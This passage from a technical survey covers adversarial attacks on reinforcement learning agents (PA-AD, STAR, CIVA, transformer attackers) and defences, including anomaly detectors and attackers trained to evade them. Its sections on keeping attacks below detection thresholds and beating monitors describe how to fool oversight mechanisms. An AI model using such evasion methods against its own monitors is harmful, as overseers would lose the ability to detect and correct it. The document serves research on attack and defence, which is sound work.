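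A size limit is only one way to define the allowed set. In one example, a victim crosses a 10-by-10 grid with lava in some cells, and the attacker may act only in two unmonitored areas. Without an attack, the victim earned 3 points. The best attack on its observations reduced that to −100, and the best attack on its actions to −160. Moving the victim to another cell did the least damage, even though it sounds like the most powerful attack. It left the victim with 0 points, because the victim could see where it really was and walked straight out of the lava.

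McMahan and colleagues proved that an attacker can compute the best attack in time polynomial in the size of the task. An attacker that doesn't know the task or the victim's policy can learn the best attack from a polynomial number of interactions. The proof requires a fixed victim policy and, if the attacker can alter rewards, a finite number of possible rewards. It also covers victims with limited memory, although the attacker's problem then grows with the size of that memory.

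### Why images are hard

Running in time polynomial in the number of states helps little when that number is enormous. An Atari victim that sees four frames of 84 by 84 pixels, with 256 brightness levels per pixel, has so many possible inputs that their number is almost 68,000 digits long. At every step, the attacker has to choose one of the inputs within ε of the true one.

The most direct method is to train an attacker with reinforcement learning to output the whole perturbation. Zhang and colleagues did this in 2021 with an attacker that later papers call SA-RL. It treats the victim and the environment together as a black box. It was the strongest attack of its time on simulated robots, whose states are a few dozen numbers. When Sun, Zheng and colleagues tested it on Atari games in *Who Is the Strongest Enemy?* (2021), it achieved almost nothing with the amount of training they gave it.

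One remedy is to simplify the attacker's problem by hand. For Pong, Russo and Proutiere reduced the picture to four numbers, the ball's two coordinates and the two paddles' heights, and let the attacker shift one of them by one pixel per step. After about 500 training episodes, the victim's score had fallen from the maximum to close to the minimum. Because these perturbations move whole objects, they also survive storage in the 8-bit format, which erases very faint perturbations. But someone first had to work out which four numbers matter, and few tasks are as simple as Pong.

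A more general remedy follows from an identity in the same paper. If the victim always takes the same action in response to the same observation, the attacker's Q-value for sending s̄ depends only on the action s̄ causes. Two false pictures that both make the victim press "left" have the same Q-value. An Atari game has at most 18 actions, so the attacker effectively has at most 18 options per step, however many pictures it could send.

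### PA-AD: a director and an actor

Sun and colleagues based their attack, PA-AD, on this difference in size. It has two parts. The "director" learns by reinforcement learning which way to push the victim's choice of action. The "actor", which doesn't learn, solves an optimisation problem at each step to find the perturbation that gives the desired push.

For a victim that always takes its preferred action, the director simply names a target action â. The actor then looks for the observation within the limit that favours â most clearly over every other action:

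maximise π(â|s̄) − max π(a|s̄) over a ≠ â, subject to ‖s̄ − s‖ ≤ ε.

When the victim chooses its actions at random, the director chooses a direction in which to shift the action probabilities. Suppose a Pong victim would move up with probability 0.7, stay with 0.2 and move down with 0.1. The director might choose to lower "up" and raise "down", leaving "stay" unchanged. The actor then searches for the picture that shifts the probabilities furthest in that direction, perhaps to 0.4, 0.2 and 0.4. In tasks with continuous actions, such as setting the torque of a joint, the director chooses a target action and the actor brings the victim's action as close to it as the limit allows. After each step, the director receives the negative of the victim's reward and updates its policy.

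The actor always pushes the victim's policy as far as it can. Sun and colleagues proved that this doesn't rule out the strongest attack, because at least one of the most damaging policies an attacker can induce in the victim lies on the outer boundary, where no further push in the same direction is possible. The best director, paired with an actor that solves its problem exactly, therefore produces the best attack within the limit. Unlike SA-RL, this method needs access to the victim's network to compute its perturbations.

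Sun and colleagues compared both with rule-based attacks that work one step at a time, using Atari games and four robots in the physics simulator MuJoCo. The table gives the victim's average score on some of these tasks. Its Atari victims learned with DQN, and the limit applies to the perturbation's maximum norm.

| Task | ε | No attack | Best rule-based attack | SA-RL | PA-AD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
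| Pong | 0.0002 | 21 | −14 | 20 | −21 |
| Boxing | 0.001 | 96 | 52 | 94 | 19 |
| Road Runner | 0.0005 | 46,278 | 5,765 | 43,615 | 0 |
| Seaquest | 0.0005 | 10,650 | 2,337 | 8,152 | 2,304 |
| Hopper | 0.075 | 3,167 | 794 | 636 | 160 |
| Walker | 0.05 | 4,472 | 1,336 | 1,086 | 804 |
| HalfCheetah | 0.15 | 7,117 | 489 | −660 | −356 |
| Ant | 0.15 | 5,687 | 268 | −872 | −2,580 |

PA-AD drove the Pong victim to the lowest possible score. Its lead over SA-RL was also large on Ant, whose state has 111 numbers, compared with 11 to 17 for the other robots. This fits the explanation that SA-RL does worse on larger problems. However, PA-AD barely beat a one-step attack on Seaquest, and it did less damage than SA-RL on HalfCheetah. The proof applies to the best possible director, which training may not find.

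Eleven of the thirteen Atari limits that Sun and colleagues report are less than half of one brightness level, so the perturbations they allow would be lost in 8-bit storage.

Sun and colleagues, like Russo and Proutiere, call an attack stealthy if its perturbations are small. They did not test whether anyone could detect the attacks. PA-AD also cannot leave an observation unchanged. If the director picks the action that the victim would take anyway, the actor still alters the observation to strengthen the victim's preference for that action.

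### STAR: choosing which inputs to change

These attacks apply the same limit, ε, to every input, although some inputs matter far more than others. STAR, the attack in *State-Aware Perturbation Optimization for Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning*, learns which inputs to concentrate on. At each step, a small network produces a mask that marks some of the numbers in the state as critical. The attack then changes each number in the direction given by the gradient, by β·ε if it is marked and by (1 − β)·ε if it is not. With β = 0.75, a marked number changes by three quarters of the limit and an unmarked one by a quarter. The mask is called "soft" because it reduces the perturbations to unmarked numbers without removing them.

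The victims were two simulated four-legged robots, Aliengo and ANYmal, which earned rewards for walking forward quickly with little effort. On Aliengo, with ε = 0.025, STAR cut the average reward by 33.9%, compared with 28.4% for the best of eight gradient attacks and 1.5% for random noise. On ANYmal, with ε = 0.1, the figures were 45.4%, 38.2% and 1.4%. The robots also walked more slowly and fell more often. STAR mostly changed the readings for body orientation and the front legs, in a rhythm that may follow the robot's steps.

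STAR did more damage than attacks that could use the full limit on every input, so choosing which inputs to perturb evidently helped. The margin on Aliengo is modest, though. The reward was 0.622 under STAR and 0.674 under the best gradient attack, each with a standard deviation of about 0.08 over 20 episodes. The comparison also leaves out SA-RL and PA-AD, the attacks that plan ahead, so it can't show whether the mask adds anything to planning.

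The paper derives STAR from a necessary and a sufficient condition for a successful attack, but the derivation fails, so the case for STAR rests on the experiments. Both conditions depend on the sum, over all actions, of the changes in the victim's action probabilities. This sum is always zero, because the probabilities add up to one with or without the attack. Every attack therefore meets the necessary condition, and only an attack that doesn't change the victim's behaviour at all meets the sufficient one.

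Stealth here means keeping perturbations small and changing irrelevant inputs as little as possible. This aim is narrower than attacking rarely, because STAR still alters the readings at every step.

### Attacks that use the past

Attackers such as PA-AD choose each perturbation from the current state, so successive perturbations may not work together. In the advantage-based temporal attack, He and colleagues instead train a transformer, the type of network behind language models, to produce the next perturbation from the recent history of states, actions and perturbations. The transformer looks at this history through three windows of 5, 10 and 20 steps.

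The network learns from recordings of earlier attacks, without interacting with the victim during training. For attacks with access to the victim's network, He and colleagues collected 40,000 recorded episodes, a fifth of them with random noise and the rest with four existing attacks. To pick out the useful parts, they estimate the advantage A of each perturbation, which is how much better it serves the attacker than the average in that situation. They then compress the estimate to

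A / (1 + λ|A|),

which stays between −1/λ and 1/λ, so that a few wildly wrong estimates can't dominate. During an attack, a second network predicts the highest advantage available in the current state, and the transformer generates a perturbation to match it.

In Breakout, this attack cut the score of a DQN victim from 356 to 6.6 and that of a victim trained with PPO, another common algorithm, from 427 to 6.9. The fast gradient sign method left them with 34 and 41 points, and PA-AD with 46 and 66. TSGE, an earlier learned attack, lowered the DQN victim's score slightly further, to 6.4. In Pong, He and colleagues attacked victims that combined one of three kinds of defence with one of four training algorithms, and their attack was the most damaging in eight of the twelve combinations.

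The theory doesn't support their explanation for these results. If the victim has no memory, the attacker faces an ordinary Markov decision process, which always has an optimal policy that depends only on the current state. McMahan and colleagues proved this for attacks in particular. Knowing the history therefore can't raise the maximum damage. It may still make a good attack easier to learn, and so may the recordings, which give the network examples of attacks that already work. The recordings made a large difference in the game Seaquest, where a DQN victim scored 2,385 undisturbed, 2,326 against an attacker that had learned from random perturbations, and 360 against one that had learned from successful attacks.

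He and colleagues limit the Euclidean norm of the perturbations and also add their average size to the network's training loss, so the attacker is penalised for size at one fixed weight. They call an attack stealthy if the altered picture closely resembles the original and detectors of adversarial examples rarely flag it. The two detectors they used judge one observation at a time.

Past observations matter more when the victim has a memory, as DreamerV3 does. This agent learns an internal model of its environment and combines each new picture with a running summary of what it has seen, so one misleading picture may have little effect on that summary. *CIVA* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) presents an attack for such victims that keeps pushing in a consistent direction.

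CIVA doesn't train an attacker by reinforcement learning. It uses the victim's critic, the part of the network that estimates the expected return. In a preparatory stage, Wang and colleagues compute 600 perturbations, each of which lowers the critic's estimate for one picture. A picture has 12,288 numbers, but a standard matrix decomposition reduces the 600 perturbations to 32 directions that capture most of what they have in common. During the attack, CIVA searches only for 32 coefficients α that say how to combine these directions, and blends each new solution α* with the previous coefficients:

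αₜ = 0.75 · αₜ₋₁ + 0.25 · α*ₜ.

With perturbations limited to ε = 24/255 in the maximum norm, CIVA reduced the return of a simulated walker from 952 to 704, a loss of 26%. Another attack, which adds the same pattern to every picture, reduced the return by 23%, and PA-AD reduced it by 17%. In Pong, CIVA cut the score from 21 to 3, while the next best attack cut it to 7 and PA-AD to 17. Wang and colleagues ran only five episodes per attack, so CIVA's small lead on the walker is uncertain.

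They also removed parts of the method one at a time on the walker. Replacing the critic's directions with 32 random ones reduced the loss from 26% to 7%. Removing both the restriction to 32 directions and the blending reduced it to 13%. Removing only the blending raised it slightly, to 27%. The damage therefore comes from the critic's directions, and the blending is there to make the attack harder to detect.

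Stealth here means that the perturbation changes little from one frame to the next and that the altered picture resembles the original. CIVA does very well on the first measure, with an average change between frames of 0.65, compared with 20 for PA-AD. It does less well on the second. In Pong it scored 0.57 on a similarity index where 1 means identical, which was lower than every attack it was compared with except the fixed pattern.

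### A limit compared with a cost

A fixed limit is easy to state as a single number, and it lets researchers directly compare two attacks that use the same limit on the same victim. It also holds at every step of every episode, not just on average.

Results are harder to compare between papers. In Pong, Sun and colleagues used PA-AD with ε = 0.0002 to lower a DQN victim's score from 21 to −21. Wang and colleagues used PA-AD in the same game with a limit about 470 times as large, but lowered their victim's score only from 21 to 17. The victims and picture sizes differed, and the implementation details probably did too. The choice of norm also affects comparisons, because on an input of 28,224 numbers, a limit of ε in the maximum norm allows a Euclidean change of up to 168ε.

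A more basic weakness of a fixed limit on perturbation size is that it doesn't restrict how often the attacker acts. In an invented example, one attack policy alters 300 observations and lowers the victim's score by 450 points, while another alters 20 and lowers it by 440, with every perturbation at the limit. Training for damage alone favors the first policy. With a penalty of only 0.1 points per perturbation, the second is better, at 438 points to 420. Such cases probably aren't rare, since the strategically-timed attack of Lin and colleagues matched the uniform attack while perturbing a quarter of the steps. Keeping perturbations small also doesn't guarantee that an attack is hard to notice.

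Training under one limit also gives only one point, whereas a multi-objective method gives a front. Repeating the training at several limits recovers a trade-off between damage and the largest change per step. Like other caps, this can find points that no weighted sum selects. The resulting curve also helps check the training, because a larger limit allows every attack that a smaller one does, so the maximum damage cannot fall as ε rises. If the measured damage falls, the attacker trained at the larger limit has not learned the best attack.

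Russo and Proutiere drew such curves without retraining at each limit. They trained at ε = 0.05 and changed only the last layer of the network for other limits, so their curves may understate the damage at those limits. *State-Aware Perturbation Optimization for Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning* also varies ε and reports that STAR's lead over two gradient attacks grows as ε increases.

Every point on these curves still belongs to an attacker that may strike at every step for free. To recover the trade-off between damage and the number of attacks, the attacker needs a second limit. One way is to add to its state a counter k of the attacks it has left. Its best value then satisfies

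V(s, k) = max over s̄ of [ r̄(s, s̄) + γ · Σ T̄(s, s̄, s′) · V(s′, k − c) ],

where the sum runs over the next states s′, and c is 0 if the attacker leaves the observation alone and 1 if it changes it. When k reaches 0, it can only leave the observation alone. This is again an ordinary Markov decision process, larger than the original by a factor of the maximum number of attacks plus one. Solving it once gives the most damage possible with no attacks, one attack, two attacks and so on, which is the whole front for that ε. For small tasks this makes the capped problem that Lin and colleagues set aside in 2017 quite manageable. PA-AD, STAR, CIVA and the advantage-based attack have no such counter.

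### Training sturdier victims

Learned attackers are also used to train victims to resist attacks. Zhang and colleagues' method, ATLA, alternates between training a victim and training an SA-RL attacker, so that each adapts to the other. Sun and colleagues replaced the SA-RL attacker with PA-AD. On the Ant robot, a victim trained with ATLA earned 3,765 points under attack by SA-RL but only 220 under attack by PA-AD. The victim trained against PA-AD earned 2,986 under the same attack. A victim's resistance to one attacker is therefore weak evidence that it can resist a better one.

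This resistance can reduce performance when there is no attack. Without an attack, the ordinary HalfCheetah victim earned 7,117 points, the one trained against PA-AD earned 6,289, and one trained with an older method, SA-PPO, earned 3,632. The effect depends on the task. On Hopper, the victim trained against PA-AD did slightly better than the ordinary one even without an attack. In the lava grid of McMahan and colleagues, the best defence is a path that avoids both unmonitored areas, and it earns the same 3 points as before. In general, however, finding even an approximately optimal defence is harder than attacking a fixed victim. It is NP-hard when the attacker can falsify observations, so no known algorithm solves every case efficiently.

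Liu, Deng and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Worst-case Attacks*, argue that a victim prepared only for the worst attack does needlessly badly when the attack is weak or absent. They train a small set of non-dominated policies before deployment, and the victim then shifts towards whichever policy earns the most reward under the conditions it meets. The set resembles a Pareto front, with possible attacks in place of objectives. Adapting takes repeated episodes, so the method offers less protection against an attacker that needs to succeed only once.

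*On the Tension Between Optimality and Adversarial Robustness in Policy Optimization* (2025) traces part of the trade-off between returns and robustness to training itself. Ordinary training tends to settle on policies that earn high returns but fail easily under attack, while training against the strongest attacker tends to produce more robust policies with lower returns. The paper attributes this to the attacker, which makes good policies harder to reach, and proposes adjusting the attacker's strength during training.

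## A detection test: low-cost attacks were not hard to detect

A defender who cannot make the victim immune to attacks can still try to notice them and stop the victim in time. In 2024, Majadas and colleagues built a detector to test whether few or small perturbations make an attack hard to notice, as researchers who train attackers have mostly assumed. They ran it against two versions of their multi-objective attack and three rule-based attacks. The version that prioritised low attack cost was about as easy to detect as the version that prioritised damage, and on average the detector did better against both than against the rule-based attacks.

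### A normal state in an impossible transition

Many detectors examine one observation at a time and measure how unusual it is. Majadas and colleagues use a 3-by-3 maze to show what such detectors miss. The victim has learned the shortest route to the goal, which takes four steps. From time step 160 on, the attacker falsifies one observation. Whenever the victim moves up from the bottom middle cell into the centre, it receives the position of the top middle cell instead.

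The top middle cell is an ordinary part of the maze, so a detector that checks only states does not flag it. But one step up cannot move the victim two cells, so the transition "bottom middle, up, top middle" never occurs without an attack, and a detector that checks whole transitions flags it. If each transition is written as a list of numbers (the row and column of both cells, a code for the action, and the reward), the false transition is at distance 1 from the nearest genuine one, even though the false state is at distance 0 from a known state.

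### How the detector works

The detector treats each transition as a vector τ = (s, a, s′, r) of the state, action, next state and reward. Majadas and colleagues first ran the trained victim for 200 episodes without an attack and recorded about 25,000 transitions per task. They then grouped these transitions with k-means, which places k centres among the data, assigns each transition to its nearest centre, moves each centre to the average of its group, and repeats the last two steps until the centres stop moving.

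During operation, the detector calculates how far each new transition is from the nearest centre,

d(τ) = min ‖τ − cᵢ‖ over all centres cᵢ,

and flags the transition if this distance exceeds a threshold βᵢ for that group. In the intended use, the victim stops at the first flag. The method reduces a long vector to a single number that is easy to monitor. It needs no model of the task and no examples of attacks, which matters because a detector trained on known attacks can miss new ones.

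The detector's weak point is its threshold, βᵢ, which Majadas and colleagues set to the average distance between the centre and the normal transitions in its group. Unless all the normal transitions are equally far from the centre, some of them are outside the threshold. If a group has four transitions at distances of 1, 2, 3 and 4, the threshold is 2.5 and the detector flags two of them. A rule that stops the victim at the first flag would therefore often stop a victim that is not under attack. The grid world with 512 or more centres is an exception, because every recorded transition coincides with a centre and all the distances are zero.

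For this reason, their second analysis is more informative about false alarms. It uses one threshold for all groups, raises it in steps from zero, and records the share of perturbed transitions flagged at each value and the share of normal transitions flagged by mistake. The area under the resulting curve (AUC) is the probability that a randomly chosen perturbed transition is further from its nearest centre than a randomly chosen normal one. A perfect detector has an AUC of 1, and guessing gives 0.5.

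### Results for five attacks

The four tasks were the 10-by-10 grid world, Cart Pole, Mountain Car and Acrobot, in which a two-part arm has to swing its free end up to a given height. The table gives the detector's reported accuracy with 1,024 centres and a separate threshold for each group.

| Attack | Grid world | Cart Pole | Mountain Car | Acrobot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multi-objective, w = 0.7 (favours damage) | 1.00 | 0.85 | 0.74 | 0.88 |
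| Multi-objective, w = 0.2 (favours low cost) | 1.00 | 0.86 | 0.80 | 0.86 |
| Uniform | 0.84 | 0.80 | 0.61 | 0.83 |
| Value-threshold | 1.00 | 0.77 | 0.69 | 0.91 |
| Strategically-timed | 1.00 | 0.69 | 0.63 | 1.00 |

In Cart Pole and Mountain Car, the detector was more accurate against both multi-objective attackers than against any rule-based attack. In Acrobot, it was more accurate against the strategically-timed and value-threshold attacks than against the multi-objective attackers. Its average accuracy over the four tasks was 0.87 and 0.88 for the multi-objective attackers, 0.84 for the value-threshold attack, 0.83 for the strategically-timed attack and 0.77 for the uniform attack. Majadas and colleagues give no error margins, so the small gaps may be due to chance. The table does rule out a large advantage for the low-cost attacker in avoiding detection. The detector was more accurate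 against it than against the other multi-objective attacker in Cart Pole and Mountain Car, and less accurate only in Acrobot.

The uniform attack was detected least on average, even though it perturbs every observation. One reason is that many of its perturbations barely change the transition or the victim's path, so the detector has little to find. Mountain Car was the hardest task for the detector because even small changes to its two state variables can mislead the victim.

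The AUC results also suggest that low-cost attacks were not hard to detect. With 1,024 centres, the AUC was above 0.8 in the grid world and Cart Pole, and the multi-objective attacks were generally the easiest to detect. By this measure, though, the attacker that favoured damage was easier to detect than the low-cost one. Detection was worse with fewer centres, because ordinary transitions then lie further from the nearest centre and look like attacks.

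### Genuine transitions in unfamiliar places

Majadas and colleagues explain the results by what happens after the perturbations. The multi-objective attacker learns to drive the victim into states that the victim rarely or never visits on its own. The attacker then stops, because it is penalized for each perturbation and the victim's own mistakes can do the rest of the damage. The victim now receives true observations, but its transitions are unlike any in the recording, so the detector flags them.

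This also explains two statements in their paper that seem to contradict each other. They say in the discussion of results that multi-objective attacks are easier to detect, and in the conclusions that a complex attack is harder to detect. Both can be true because a complex attack is easier to detect at the level of the episode but harder to label transition by transition. Suppose an attacker makes 3 perturbations, the victim then makes 40 genuine transitions in unfamiliar states, and the detector flags all 43. All 43 warnings are correct for an operator who wants to know whether the episode is under attack, but 40 are wrong for an analyst who wants to know which observations were false.

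The difference also matters for interpreting the uniform attack's low figures. If 0.61 is the share of its perturbed transitions that the detector flags in Mountain Car, and the flags are independent, the chance that five perturbations in a row escape detection is 0.39⁵, or about 1%. An episode can last 200 steps, so the detector would almost certainly notice the attack, even though it misses many individual perturbations.

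This explanation is incomplete. Flags on genuine transitions count as false alarms in the AUC, so they should make the multi-objective attack look harder to detect, but it looked easier. Its perturbed transitions must also have been unusually far from the centres. The attacker may have chosen larger noise than the rule-based attackers, which picked theirs at random, or the victim may already have been in unfamiliar states when it was next perturbed. Larger noise is a less likely explanation for the low-cost attacker, which is penalised more for it. Majadas and colleagues also attribute the strategically-timed attack's *lower* AUC to a detour through unfamiliar states, so the detour alone cannot explain why one attack is easier to detect than the other.

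They suggest reducing the false alarms by letting the victim explore more while the detector's data are collected, so that the data cover more of the places an attacker might drive the victim to. That should help label transitions, but it would also remove some of the evidence that an episode is under attack.

### What the test cannot show

The most important limitation is that none of the attackers had trained against the detector. The multi-objective attacker's reward penalised the size of its perturbations but not detection, so nothing discouraged it from leaving the victim in a conspicuous place. The test therefore shows that keeping perturbations small does not by itself make an attack hard to detect. An attacker penalised directly for detectability might behave quite differently.

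The comparison between attacks also has gaps. Majadas and colleagues do not report how many perturbations each attacker made or how much damage it did, so readers cannot compare detectability at equal damage. They also give a single threshold of 1.4 for the value-threshold attack. In Cart Pole, where a good policy earns a discounted return of about 95 over one of their 300-step episodes, this threshold would trigger an attack at nearly every step. In Mountain Car, where the standard reward is −1 per step, it would never trigger one. They must have rescaled the values or rewards in a way the paper does not describe, so the timing of this attack is unclear.

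Timing affects detection because normal transitions vary more at some stages of an episode than at others. Majadas and colleagues found that attacks near the start were harder to detect, since episodes begin in many different ways, and that the value-threshold attack was easier to detect because it came late. Mittag, Dazeley and Vamplew (2026) control for timing in *OOD-RL-Bench* by comparing each detector's scores after a disturbance with its scores at the same time steps in undisturbed episodes. They tested eight detectors on nine kinds of disturbance in the game Lunar Lander. Several detectors recognised altered observations easily, but all had difficulty with delayed observations, which are genuine readings that arrive late. These disturbances were simulated faults, not learned attacks, but the same comparison would show how much of the difference in how easily the five attacks are detected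 comes from their timing.

Finally, the tasks are small, so the recording of 25,000 transitions covers much of what can happen in a grid world or in Cart Pole. In a task with camera images, many genuine transitions would be far from anything in a recording of that size, and the plain distance between two images is weak evidence of whether one can follow from the other.

### Two defences from 2022

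Two earlier defences from the same circle of researchers try to do more than stop the victim. The defence by Villanueva and colleagues, who included all three researchers behind the 2020 proposal, replaces an observation it classifies as false with an estimate of the true one, so the victim can continue. It must label individual transitions correctly, or it will overwrite genuine observations.

Their detector estimates the density of normal transitions around a new one, and flags the new transition if that density is lower than for any transition in the recording. To avoid flagging a victim that has strayed slightly from its usual path, they made the recording with a policy that chose a random action 10% of the time. They tried eight ways of estimating density or finding outliers, including k-means, and avoided neural networks because an attacker can craft a perturbation that fools both the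 victim and the detecting network. The recovery step looks up recorded transitions with a similar previous state, action and reward, and averages their next states. The formula as printed gives more weight to more distant matches, which is presumably a mistake.

The experimenters tested the system on the three rule-based attacks but not on the multi-objective one. In Cart Pole, the victim scored 200 points undisturbed, 117 under the uniform attack, 53 under the strategically-timed attack and 51 under the value-threshold attack. When the experimenters restored the true state after every detection, several detectors labelled transitions perfectly under all three attacks. With the system's own recovery step, the best detectors still restored full performance under the uniform and strategically-timed attacks, but none restored more than 12% of full performance under the value-threshold attack.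 That attack strikes many times in a row, so each estimate builds on the previous one. The errors accumulate until the detector fails.

Detection accuracy also depends heavily on how the test is set up. Using k-means, the 2022 system from Villanueva and colleagues reached an accuracy of 1.00 against all three attacks in Mountain Car, while the 2024 detector reached only 0.61 to 0.69 against its versions of the same attacks. The two studies used different victims and different noise. The 2022 system also used a more lenient threshold and rescaled the variables, whereas the 2024 paper describes plain distances without rescaling. Rescaling alone can change accuracy substantially. In Cart Pole, under the uniform attack, the density method DBSCAN had an accuracy of 1.00 with one kind of rescaling and 0.63 with another.

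The other defence draws on safe reinforcement learning, which studies how agents can avoid dangerous situations while they learn and act. García Serrano and Sagredo Olivenza (2022), in *Instance-based defense against adversarial attacks in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, give each state a risk value that rises with its distance from familiar states, and use it to identify and prevent dangerous situations. They evaluated the defence on four Atari games, which are much larger tasks than Cart Pole. A measure based only on distance between states should detect a victim that has reached an unfamiliar state, but it would miss the false position in the 3-by-3 maze because that state is familiar to the agent.

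### Attackers that train against the detector

The detection test did not include an attacker that learns to avoid the detector, but *Decentralized Anomaly Detection in Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Kazari, Shereen and Dán, 2023) includes one for teams of cooperating agents. The attacker takes over the actions of one team member. The other members predict that agent's actions from their own observations, and raise an alarm if its actions are too improbable for too long.

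The attacker knows the detector and can see the scores it gives. The attacker tries to minimise the team's reward while keeping its own expected score above the alarm threshold. A Lagrange multiplier λ turns this constraint into a penalty, and a higher λ makes the attacker more cautious. In StarCraft battles and a chasing game, cautious attackers were harder to detect but did less damage, so the detector limited how much harm an attacker could do undetected.

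Results were different in Level-Based Foraging, a food-collecting game. An attacker trained only for damage was easy to detect, with an AUC of 0.98, but an attacker trained against the detector did the same damage and was detected only about a fifth of the time. Kazari and colleagues suggest that the agents may see too little of what their teammates see to predict them well, or that the task may need such precise cooperation that a slight change in one agent's behaviour ruins it. Either way, a detector's success against attackers that ignore it can be a poor predictor of its success against attackers trained to evade it.

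Kazari, Shereen and Dán (2025), in *Distributed Detection of Adversarial Attacks in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, extended the detector to continuous actions such as motor torques. Each agent predicts a teammate's action as a bell-shaped distribution and calculates a score z from how far the actual action is from the prediction. Without an attack, the average score m is known in advance, so the detector can add up deviations from it over time. An attacker that knows this receives the reward

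−(R + λ · Σ |z − m|),

where R is the team's reward and the sum runs over the agents watching. This has the same form as the weighted sum in the 2020 proposal, with detectability in place of attack cost.

The table shows the damage and the AUC for two of the four tasks: World Comm, in which a team chases an opponent, and Pistonball, in which a row of pistons moves a ball. The AUC here refers to whole episodes, unlike in the test by Majadas and colleagues.

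| Attacker | World Comm: damage | World Comm: AUC | Pistonball: damage | Pistonball: AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained for damage only | 10.9 | 0.995 | 145.5 | 0.999 |
| Trained against the detector, version 1 | 9.8 | 0.992 | 133.1 | 0.907 |
| Trained against the detector, version 2 | 7.5 | 0.912 | 89.3 | 0.876 |
| Random actions | 7.2 | 0.677 | 26.5 | 0.997 |
| Gradient attack | 2.9 | 0.884 | 13.5 | 0.581 |

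In both tasks, the attackers trained against the detector did somewhat less damage and became somewhat harder to detect. Kazari and colleagues conclude that only attacks with very little impact can escape detection, but their figures don't fully support this. In World Comm, random actions did two thirds of the damage of the strongest attack with an AUC of only 0.677. They did nearly as much damage as version 2 and were far harder to detect, even though version 2 was trained to avoid detection. In Tag, another chasing game, random actions did slightly more damage than version 2 and were also harder to detect. Training evidently did not find the best available trade-offs, so these results probably understate how much damage an attacker could do without being detected.

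### When attacking less often does help

The detectors in Majadas et al. and Villanueva et al. check transitions one at a time. A detector that averages over a long period is more sensitive to how often the attacker acts. *Fundamental Limits of Man-in-the-Middle Attack Detection in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Rani and Franceschetti, 2026) studies an attacker that first watches the system to learn how it behaves, then feeds the victim invented observations while steering the real system elsewhere.

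The victim has no model of its environment, only its Q-values. After each step it calculates

D = Q(s, a) − r − γ · max Q(s′, a′),

the gap between the return it expected and what it now expects after seeing the reward and the next state. Without an attack, the average gap for each state and action stays close to zero, apart from errors in the victim's Q-values. If those errors are at most e, the average gap is at most (1 + γ)e, and anything larger indicates an attack. Flaws in the attacker's picture of the system push the average away from zero by at least some amount Φ. Given enough data, detection without false alarms is guaranteed if

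ν · Φ > 2(1 + γ)e,

where ν is the fraction of steps at which the attacker acts. With γ = 0.4 and e = 0.1, a constant attack requires Φ to be above 0.28, while an attack at a quarter of the steps requires it to be above 1.12. An attacker that acts less often can therefore afford larger flaws in its invented observations.

Rani and Franceschetti also prove that the experience the victim needs grows in proportion to the attacker's. Their simulations support this, but only for a random walk with 11 states. The simulated attacker learns a model of the system and gets no reward for damage, so the experiment does not show how a multi-objective attacker would fare against the same detector.

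## Attacks on actions limited by statistical detectability

An attacker trained against one detector may still be easy for another to detect. In *Balancing detectability and performance of attacks on the control channel*, Russo and Proutiere (2021) therefore limit the evidence that an attack leaves for any observer, even one using the best possible statistical test. Their attacker replaces the victim's chosen action before it reaches the environment, and the victim cannot see the replacement.

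### The attacker's decision process

At each step, the attacker sees the true state s and the action a that the victim has chosen, and sends the environment an action ā, which may be the same one. The environment moves to a new state s′, where the victim chooses its next action a′. The probability of this outcome is

π(a′|s′) · P(s′|s, ā),

where P(s′|s, ā) is the transition probability that earlier formulas wrote as T(s, ā, s′). As with attacks on observations, this is an ordinary Markov decision process as long as the victim's policy π stays fixed. Its states are the pairs (s, a).

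The attacker's reward is −r(s, a), the negative of the victim's. Russo and Proutiere assume that the victim calculates its reward from the state and the action it intended, as engineers often do in control systems. An altered action then doesn't affect the victim's reward at that step and can lower later rewards only through the states it leads to. The victim also can't use the reward to notice the attack.

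They prove that no attack can lower the victim's expected return by more than

2γR/(1 − γ)² · max TV(P(·|s, a), P(·|s, ā)),

where R is the largest reward per step and the maximum runs over all states and pairs of actions. TV, the total variation distance, is the largest difference between the probabilities that the two actions give to any set of next states. The victim's policy does not appear in this bound. It did appear in their 2019 bound for attacks on observations, where a victim whose actions vary smoothly with what it observes has less to lose. Smoothness is no help when the attacker overrides the action itself. Russo and Proutiere infer that the damage depends mostly on the environment, that a robust policy may not exist, and that detection may be the better defence.

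The bound only weakly supports that inference. With γ = 0.99 and R = 1, it equals 19,800 times the total variation distance, but the victim can lose at most 100 points. The bound is therefore informative only if no replacement action changes the next-state probabilities by more than about half a percentage point. Its maximum also covers states that a careful victim never enters, such as the unmonitored areas in the lava grid of McMahan and colleagues. They proved that a victim can compute its best memoryless defence efficiently when the attacker cannot falsify observations, so altered actions are in one respect easier to defend against than falsified observations.

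### Limits on size and budgets over time

Earlier attacks on actions limited the size of the change. *Spatiotemporally Constrained Action Space Attacks on Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Lee, Ghadai and colleagues, 2019) compared two such limits for continuous actions, such as engine thrust. Its short-sighted attack may change every action by up to b. Its look-ahead attack has a total budget B for a window of H steps and can divide it unevenly among them.

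The look-ahead attacker needs the victim's network and a copy of its training environment. It simulates the whole window, uses gradients to find a harmful perturbation for each step, and shrinks the perturbations until they fit the budget. It then applies the first perturbation and plans again with the remaining budget.

Lee and colleagues set b = B/H so that both attackers had the same total budget. In Lunar Lander, where the victim has to land a spacecraft, only the look-ahead attack lowered the reward when B was 3 and H was 5. With B = 5, both attacks lowered the reward, but the look-ahead attack lowered it far more. Its advantage shrank at larger budgets. In one episode, the spacecraft landed, and the attacker then made it take off again and hover, which wasted fuel. After step 270, the attacker spent its budget only on the vertical thrust, not the sideways thrust.

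Lee and colleagues left detectability to future work. Russo and Proutiere argue that capping the size of a perturbation does not provide stealth, partly because the effect of a cap depends on how the victim looks for attacks. A cap helps if the victim measures the distance between the signal and a reference, and the attacker knows which distance measure the victim uses. A victim that never sees the altered action cannot make this comparison and has to judge by the action's consequences.

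The other reason is that a cap does not account for the dynamics of the environment. A motor command that is 1% too strong is undetectable among the random jolts of a robot walking on gravel, but immediately noticeable on a simulated track where the same command always has the same effect.

### Detection as the search for a change point

An observer sees the sequence of the victim's states and chosen actions. The attack begins at an unknown step, after which the transition probabilities change. In statistics, detecting such a change is called quickest change detection. The observer tries to raise an alarm as soon as possible after the change, while keeping the average time between false alarms to at least T steps.

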